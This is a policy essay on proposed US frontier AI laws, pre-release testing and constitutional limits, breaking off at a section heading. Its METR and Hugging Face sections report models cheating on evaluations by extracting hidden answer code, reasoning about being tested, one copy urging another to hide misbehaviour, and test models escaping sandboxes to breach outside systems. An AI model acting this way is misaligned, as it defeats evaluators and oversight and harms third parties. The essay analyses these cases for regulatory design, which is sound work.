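Obernolte wants national rules that don't hold back American innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes him as a former video game entrepreneur with a graduate degree in AI and close ties to Trump's wing of his party. His co-author, Trahan, may soon pursue a stricter bill without him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and that he had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She is a Democrat, and her party will be in the majority from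 January. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it anyway.

Anthropic's draft is known only through secondhand reports. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account, in which only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only after persuading a federal judge. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

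Anthropic has an interest in these limits, because Commerce had shut down the company's best models four months earlier without going to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to court need not be slow, since a judge can act within hours in an emergency. But Commerce would need to have evidence ready for the court before it could stop a model.

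The draft may also cover companies that the FRONTIER Act regulates lightly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the June framework behind the draft applies to developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A developer that spends that much on research would therefore have to test its models and publish safety plans even if it had no product to sell.

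On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would let the government block models that independent testers find unsafe. Bullock agreed with many of these ideas but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them, because the October draft contained nothing so strong.

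The Senate draft is even vaguer. It would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and would create a power to block releases, but Stan reports that the extent of this power was undecided in September. Ted Cruz, one of the Republican negotiators, has emphasised biological and nuclear threats. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts on testing. Her position should be stronger once Democrats control the Senate.

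Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democrat, objects to companies writing their own rules. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants her state to remain able to set its own safeguards, and thinks developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release. But the emergency power Jacobs describes is for stopping dangerous models, and a poorly tested model isn't necessarily dangerous. Senator Mark Warner has also used the name SAFE AI Act for a different proposal, which Crowell & Moring describe as a federal process for testing and verifying models.

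### Would an "imminent" standard catch inadequate testing?

Suppose a developer releases a powerful model after one week of weak tests. The tests find nothing alarming, but they could easily have missed a danger. Commerce's power to stop the model under the FRONTIER Act depends partly on the word "imminent".

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This could mean that the risk must exist now, even if a disaster might be years away, or, more narrowly, that the disaster itself must be close. The definition favours the broader reading because it describes the risk, not the harm. But "imminent" would then add very little, since almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model is present. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something more when it wrote a section on emergencies.

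Even on the broad reading, Commerce must find a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe. Poor testing leaves the danger unknown, so it isn't evidence of danger by itself, but it could strengthen other evidence. If the developer's previous model had come close to helping novices make a biological weapon, and the new one was much better at biology, Commerce could reasonably treat the lack of new tests as alarming. It would have little evidence against a new developer with no such record.

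In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage came nowhere near $1 billion, but an order under the bill would be based on the risk of future harm. Commerce could have argued that agents which had already escaped their developer's control might do far worse next time. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, while the government can act only on large events. Commerce would hear about a theft of weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, but could issue an order only if it could connect the incident to a possible catastrophe.

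The AI Kill Switch Act, the separate proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, defines incidents more broadly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, developers would have to report events including unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and concealment of a capability from monitoring. But such incidents would reveal poor testing only after something had gone wrong.

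The FRONTIER Act has another route to a court order. Commerce could write rules requiring frameworks to include certain tests before release. If a large developer skipped those tests, the attorney general could ask a court to make it comply, without showing that the model was dangerous. This could work well, but it depends on Commerce writing demanding rules, and a court might order the tests without withdrawing the model in the meantime. It also would not cover companies in the lowest tier, because they need no framework.

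### Shown danger or proof of safety

An emergency power affects only the few models that officials have reason to fear. It also requires the government to give its reasons, which partly protects developers from political pressure. If nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, a requirement of proof could keep every new model off the market, including the harmless ones, because tests would be inconclusive.

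One argument for requiring proof of safety before deployment is that a disaster may happen too quickly for an emergency order to prevent it. Commerce cannot recall a model that has been stolen or downloaded, and the first clear evidence of danger may be an attack that uses it. Regulators can also hesitate to withdraw a product that people already use, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash.

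Requiring proof of safety before sale also makes developers look for risks they might otherwise avoid finding. They produce most of the evidence about their own models, so under an emergency power alone they may be safer not looking too closely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework goes furthest in this direction and would require high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release.

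The choice between reviews and emergency orders depends heavily on how much more often reviews would catch a dangerous model. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of which is dangerous, and each review causes a 60-day delay that costs $500 million, for a total of $10 billion. If reviews catch the dangerous model 80% of the time, while emergency orders stop it before any harm 30% of the time, reviews are worthwhile when the model would cause more than $20 billion of harm if nothing stopped it. If reviews catch it only 40% of the time, that harm would have to exceed $100 billion.

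Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that tests are good enough for any system that judges models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future, and that official approval could make dangerous work look safe. Their objection applies to emergency orders too, since the Commerce Department would have to recognise the danger before it could act.

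ARI (2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make federal minimum standards the main protection. On its website, the group says the government would examine each covered developer from the start and keep emergency powers for threats the standards did not anticipate. Private evaluators might later take over some of the work, but the group says they could never replace the government's authority to act.

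A smaller change to the FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap. Congress could let Commerce suspend a release when a developer has not completed the required tests, much as the SEC can issue a stop order against a company that refuses to cooperate. Commerce would have to lift the order as soon as the developer supplied adequate results. It would need to prove only that the required results were missing, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is near.

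## Applying product approval to AI: published designs and the limits of testing

A power to suspend models that lack required test results is only as useful as the tests. Drug and aircraft regulators know which tests to require and roughly how much a good result proves. Several researchers have examined whether an AI regulator could know this too, and one report sets out a complete approval process.

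### Where AI fits the drug model badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, also led the study of FDA deadlines. He and Ezell stress that compulsory tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because it can refuse their drugs, and the test results help it decide which drugs to refuse. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

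Product approval depends on the product staying the same, as a drug does. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and either change can alter the risk. It is then unclear whether the old test results still apply or whether the altered model needs a new approval. The company that deploys a model may also not have trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

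Uncertainty about the harms is a deeper problem. Toxicologists know that a new drug may damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and what it can lead to. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance. People may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, which is called "Knightian uncertainty", or they may be unable even to complete the list, which is called "deep ambiguity". Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

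Harm from AI can also spread to people who have never used the model, whereas a drug mainly affects those who take it. Developers may move to countries with looser rules, so requiring approval in one country gives limited protection. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international requirements matter far more for AI than for drugs.

They also doubt that a regulator could see enough of what developers do. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its testing requirements. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. AI developers also face far less scrutiny than banks, for which American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

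Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and regulators could detect large training runs from the computing power and money they consume. Regulators could also learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, before they gain the power to block deployment. American drug regulation developed in this order. The government gained power to remove bad products in 1906 and to review new drugs in 1938, while pharmacology and statistics improved. European drug regulators, once laxer than the FDA, became stricter over time instead of competing to be lenient.

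The disclosure laws in California and New York are lighter rules of this kind. Drug regulators took most of a century to learn what they know, and disasters prompted much of it. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the world might not easily recover from the worst AI risks, so a regulator that learned from each failure might learn too late.

### A certification process modelled on aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type certification to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would supervise each model in five stages:

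1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing power it intends to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and need no further approval.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It must describe the model and the training schedule, predict the model's abilities at several points during training, and show that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. A board of officials and outside experts checks the application.
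3. **During training.** The developer tests the unfinished model and compares the results with its predictions. If the model is much more capable than expected, the board can pause training. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them.
4. **Before release.** The developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating where and how the developer may use it. Any other deployment is illegal.
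5. **After release.** The developer retests the model as new ways of drawing out its abilities appear, and reports incidents. Inspectors can suspend or revoke the certificate.

The predictions in the second stage are the most original part. They give developers a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's abilities means paying for unnecessary safeguards and underestimating them risks a pause. The regulator also learns early whether developers understand what they are building.

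The process also addresses a weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. If a developer fine-tunes its model during the final review, it must repeat a large, representative sample of the tests it has already run. The rule is looser after release, when the developer can usually keep the model on sale while testing a change.

*Certified Safe* argues that the requirements should be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive. One specific FAA rule requires an airliner's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. An equivalent rule for AI might cap the share of harmful answers on a standard test of bias. But a precise list of requirements is likely to leave out dangers that nobody has learned to measure, and a model that passes may then seem safer than it is. The report suggests that a new regulator might rely more on broad principles at first, but this would leave developers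 with the kind of uncertainty that Governor Hochul criticised in New York's ban.

The report rates five difficulties as "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without significant further work on them:

- **Illegal deployment.** A developer could have one model certified and release another, or secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth when an employee defied his supervisors. A developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password.
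- **Choosing the requirements.** Nobody can yet list everything a model must satisfy to be ready for release.
- **Proving that a model meets them.** The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001. The report considers that level of precision unreasonable for AI.
- **An ageing threshold.** The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed compute threshold would increasingly miss capable models, but lowering it could swamp the regulator.
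- **Delay.** Slow reviews might cost the United States its lead in AI.

Money and legal powers would help with the first and last of these. A regulator could, for example, pay whistleblowers or hire more reviewers. But money and legal powers would not by themselves produce experiments that reliably show a model to be safe.

### Which products to approve, and what delay costs

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring approval of foundation models before sale, and a second approval for their use in critical or high-risk areas. Outside auditors would take part in the review, and developers would have to notify the regulator before large training runs. Websites that host models would have to suspend harmful ones, so that some control remains after a developer publishes the weights.

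The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the models they are built on. Testers can check whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice, but they cannot list every way a general model might cause harm. For the models themselves, the institute recommends mandatory documentation and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

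AI Now's approach makes sense for a medical or hiring tool, whose purpose is known. It does little about someone who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack, because an attacker doesn't submit an application for review. A law on catastrophic risk therefore has to require testing of the model itself, even though that is harder. The institute also wants developers to prove their products' benefits. That evidence would be essential under the FRONTIER Act, which allows benefits to outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

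Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, revived the comparison with drugs when he said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe". The White House chief of staff soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay prompted by his remark, argues that such a rule would delay benefits across the economy. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans could buy it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are rarely blamed when patients die waiting for a drug, though they are blamed when one they approved harms someone.

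The essay adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. It also predicts that large companies could get through an approval process that start-ups, universities and open-source developers could not.

These objections apply less to a short, narrow review. The 10 to 15 years are counted from a drug's discovery, whereas the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would allow at most 60 days. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Frontier developers already run many tests, and *Certified Safe* proposes doing much of the planning during the months of training. A high compute threshold would also spare most small developers. Users would still have existing models during a review, so they would miss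 only the new model's improvements.

The objection that approval causes delay is serious if the regulator demands proof that nobody can supply. Research on the drug lag suggests that a well-staffed agency can work quickly, but adding reviewers will not help if the available tests cannot produce the required proof.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers put *n* dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

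| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that received a million dangerous requests a year would answer 3,000 of them. Testers would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show by testing alone that a model met a limit of one failure in a billion, the figure the FAA uses for catastrophic failures per flight hour.

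Running that many trials is more feasible for software than for aircraft. If an automated trial cost a tenth of a cent, 3 billion would cost $3 million. But a person or another program must judge the answers, and if the judge missed half of the failures, the bound would double. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

Neither assumption holds for misuse. Attackers keep changing a request until one version works, rather than picking requests at random. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then reuse the successful wording and publish it, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for people who copy it.

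Every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share any flaw in them, much as a single fire can disable two supposedly independent flight controls. Test questions may also overlap. If testers produce 1,000 trials by rewording 20 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, they have only 20 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%, not 0.3%.

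For these reasons, testers often attack a model deliberately, a practice known as red teaming. If skilled testers obtain dangerous help, they have shown that the model can provide it, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not succeed with the time and tools they had. Red teaming can therefore justify stopping a model more easily than it can prove the model safe. A statute could still impose a duty of process by specifying the expertise, time and access to the model that testers must have.

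### When the result depends on the scoring

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on the tester's judgment. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

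The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A law that covered models with a time horizon above 24 hours would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of these methods but not the first. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model does the work as instructed, while counting it as success gives more credit to an ability to defeat the test, which may itself be dangerous.

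METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The task suite also has too few long tasks to produce one. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR nevertheless judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgment may be sound, but a court reviewing a ban would have to decide how much weight to give an expert opinion that did not rest on the main test.

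OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. A statute that relies on evaluators would need to let them report unfavourable findings without the developer's consent. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring evaluators to report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

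### Models that recognise a test

Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. METR later observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

This does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol hid its worst behaviour from METR. The model cheated fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer.

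The statistics are weaker still if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Even a billion clean trials would then be little evidence of what it does for real users. According to METR, traditional pre-release tests cannot establish that a model has not learned to evade monitoring. To establish that, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A law could require developers to give evaluators the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and records of its behaviour inside the company. In this case, METR had the chain of thought and some information about internal incidents. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. A regulator might accept the reasoning as evidence only if the developer had avoided such training.

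### Safety cases for AI

Since no single test can show that a model is safe, a developer could combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, as British nuclear operators do. *Certified Safe* recommends Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers have used for railways, submarines and aircraft, to draw the argument as a tree. The main claim goes at the top, the smaller claims it depends on go below it, and the evidence for each goes at the bottom. *Certified Safe* cites a complete example for advanced AI by Joshua Clymer and colleagues.

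A developer might claim, for instance, that releasing its model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the model has the knowledge, the developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent novices from getting it, which involves several further claims:

- Filters stop dangerous answers, even when users disguise their questions.
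- The company detects and blocks people who keep trying.
- Thieves cannot easily take the weights and run the model without the filters.

A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim in the argument. If the company plans to publish the weights, the last claim fails and the other two no longer support the conclusion. If testers find a way to disguise requests that gets past the filters, the developer must fix the filters or show that its monitoring is enough. The developer can also state in advance which findings would invalidate the case, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must do in their model reports.

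A safety case makes assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't strengthen weak evidence. If a model can recognise tests, every part of the argument that relies on its behaviour in tests is doubtful. The writer may also start from the desired conclusion, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. A law could reduce that danger by requiring an independent evaluator to look for counterarguments and allowing the regulator to reject the case if even one essential claim lacks support.

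Safety cases best fit the combined duty modelled on section 11 of the Securities Act, because they record what the developer investigated and why it believed the model was acceptably safe.

### The Hugging Face breach

In all these designs except *Certified Safe*, most of the scrutiny comes shortly before a model's release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing did serious harm, and no one had yet proposed releasing the model mainly responsible.

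OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. It was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

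A ban on deployment would not have applied, because OpenAI had not made that model available to outsiders. A ban that also covered internal use might not have applied either. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered internal use but exempted reasonable evaluation, so under a similar law OpenAI could have argued that its tests were exempt. The state would have replied that an evaluation with inadequate isolation is not reasonable.

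The breach also reveals a risk in testing requirements. Evaluators have good reason to reduce a model's safeguards, because they want to learn what it could do without them. A law that requires such tests but doesn't say how to contain them could increase the danger the tests are meant to measure. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to run risky experiments in protected environments and to have their security checked before training. Those rules would have addressed the right problem, although an official might have approved the faulty isolation that OpenAI trusted.

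CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs, described in its technical report, that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

In a negligence case, those signs could help Hugging Face, or anyone else who suffered a loss, to show that the harm was foreseeable. They resemble the red flags in the WorldCom case.

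Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore leaves out most of the period in which the warning signs appeared, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's account of what it knew. A statute could prevent this by letting the regulator, not the developer, set the scope of an investigation after a serious incident.

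A law could cover dangerous AI tests without requiring approval for all research by adapting the FDA's 30-day notice period for human trials. A developer could have to notify a regulator before testing a highly capable model with reduced safeguards, and explain how it would isolate the model and who could stop the test. The regulator could block an unsafe plan, while tests of less capable models went ahead without notice. A 30-day wait might be too long for researchers investigating an urgent flaw, so the law would need a faster route for them, with the same isolation requirements.

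## Limits set by US constitutional and administrative law

A court could strike down even a well-designed deployment ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined the most likely grounds for a challenge and concluded that Congress could lawfully require approval before a model's release if it drafted the statute carefully. That seems right, although some of the rulings they cite support this conclusion less than they suggest.

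### When software and model outputs count as speech

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech. In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to post strong encryption software online, and two academics sued. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and that the licensing rules were unlawful. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it decided. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must consider what the code can do.

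Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with each other, whereas nobody reads billions of weights for their meaning. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and report that *Bernstein* denied object code protection, but the panel expressly left open whether it is protected.

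A developer may not gain much by proving that model weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer programs can be speech, but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting one that unlocked DVDs. The court allowed the ban because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

The law on chatbot answers is less developed. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let the company behind Character.AI assert its users' right to receive a chatbot's output, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

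In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that developers also exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies express themselves when they moderate posts under their own standards. But the Court sent the case and its companion back to lower courts, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a concurrence whether the same reasoning would apply if a company left the decisions to an AI tool. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) points out that the Court also faulted the plaintiffs for challenging whole laws instead of particular applications. A developer might therefore do better to challenge a refusal to let it deploy one model than to challenge the entire statute.

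### Dangerous function and disfavoured content

If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If the law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

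In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which Mark and Scher do not discuss, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data. It also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security, although much of the feared harm had not yet happened. Judges would need to give similar weight to predictions of harm to uphold a law on catastrophic AI risk.

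Lower courts have recently reached preliminary rulings on both sides of the line:

- In September 2026 a judge found that Montana's law on election deepfakes probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate (Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).
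- In August a court largely rejected arguments by Google, TikTok and Meta that California could not restrict addictive feeds for children, according to EPIC (2026), an advocacy group that supported the state.

The Montana judge's order protected only the people who had sued, because the Supreme Court restricted broader injunctions in 2025. If a developer won a similar order against a deployment ban, it might protect only that developer, and its competitors would have to sue too.

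A ban on models that can help a novice make a biological weapon targets an ability, but testers measure that ability by reading the model's answers, so a developer could argue that the ban restricts speech based on its content. Mark and Scher think a court might agree, and that the law could still survive strict scrutiny if it defined the dangerous information narrowly. A drafter can strengthen the government's case by defining the danger as help towards a listed physical harm, and by excluding information that is already public, as the FRONTIER Act does. A US law that copied China's tests for "socialist core values" would almost certainly fail.

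Rules that require companies to disclose evidence can also raise free-speech problems, because they compel speech. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Appeals judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing in November 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). If they uphold the law, states can be more confident in requiring factual safety reports.

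### When a licence is a prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust such rules because an official can suppress lawful speech simply by withholding permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

1. The board must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period.
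2. The court must decide promptly.
3. The government must prove that it may suppress the film.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events, the Court held that content-neutral permit rules need not meet the *Freedman* requirements, but it still required standards clear enough for a judge to review permit decisions. Mark and Scher therefore overstate the point when they write that a licensing scheme needs no such safeguards if it ignores content.

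If courts treated model approval like film approval, they would probably reject a review with no deadline. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be especially vulnerable because it would halt work until a new department was ready. The 60-day limit in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would help that bill survive a challenge. A statute could also satisfy *Freedman* without deemed approval, by requiring the agency to ask a judge for more time before the deadline passed.

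The third safeguard would damage approval regulation more, because it would shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. That gives drafters a strong reason to tie their rules to function.

### Open weights and secret research

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case. Unlike a company that sells access to a model, which is running a service, someone who posts weights is publishing something that researchers study and build on. But the government also has its strongest reason to act in advance here, because penalizing the publisher later would not bring back the copies.

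Mark and Scher compare releasing open weights to the teaching at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching foreign terrorist organisations how to use international law, without proof that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently and covered only help coordinated with those organisations, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with them.

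*Corley* gives the government better support, since it allowed a ban on posting a program because of what the program did. The danger there was certain, however, because the program plainly unlocked DVDs. A statute on model weights would be easier to defend if it applied only after tests had shown a specified dangerous ability. It could also let qualified researchers study the weights under secure conditions and leave developers free to publish papers about the model.

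Controls on research itself would face a harder test. The main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person with no access to government files. In 1979 the government sought an order under the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A trial judge granted the order, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

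Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research, but expect courts to demand proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage before stopping publication. They attribute this test to the Supreme Court's decision on the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, but the phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. The Court itself said only, in a short opinion, that the government had not met its heavy burden. Either standard would be harder to meet for AI than for hydrogen bombs, because the bombs' destructive power had been demonstrated, while the worst AI dangers remain predictions. Secrecy would also be harder to enforce, because anyone with a computer can try a published AI method, whereas building a bomb requires rare materials.

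### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to push power companies from coal to cleaner energy, because an old provision on pollution did not clearly authorise it.

Regulating frontier models would surely count as a major question. Mark and Scher find no existing statute that gives an agency general power over their release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which they regard as a way to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models under export-control law raised similar doubts.

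A new statute avoids the problem if it states plainly that the agency may refuse, suspend or restrict a release. The doctrine could still limit the agency later. If Congress gave it power to address the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, and it began blocking models because they threatened jobs, a court would probably stop it.

Congress must also choose its words more carefully than it once did. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a law required new approval after any "substantial modification", and the agency decided that this included connecting a model to new software, a court could reject that interpretation even if it was reasonable.

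But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges then check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. The law in this example should therefore direct the agency to define "substantial modification" by rule.

The ruling left in place courts' deference to agencies on scientific facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's assumptions about nuclear waste and held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency must still explain its decisions. If it classified GPT-5.6 Sol using one of METR's three very different estimates, it would have to justify that choice.

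### Is "unreasonable risk" too vague?

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let the agency fill in details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle". This limit is weak in practice. The only year in which the Supreme Court struck down statutes for breaking it was 1935. The Court has accepted phrases as broad as "in the public interest", and in June 2025 it rejected a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. An AI law that used the phrase "unreasonable risk", which has been in chemical safety law since 1976, would therefore probably survive, especially if Congress also listed the harms and factors the agency should consider. The three justices who dissented in 2025 would enforce the limit more strictly.

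A state ban without a regulator, like New York's December 2025 law, raises a different problem because the Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts accept broad standards such as reasonable care, but they demand more precision when a law restricts speech or imposes criminal penalties.

### How rulemaking delays technical standards

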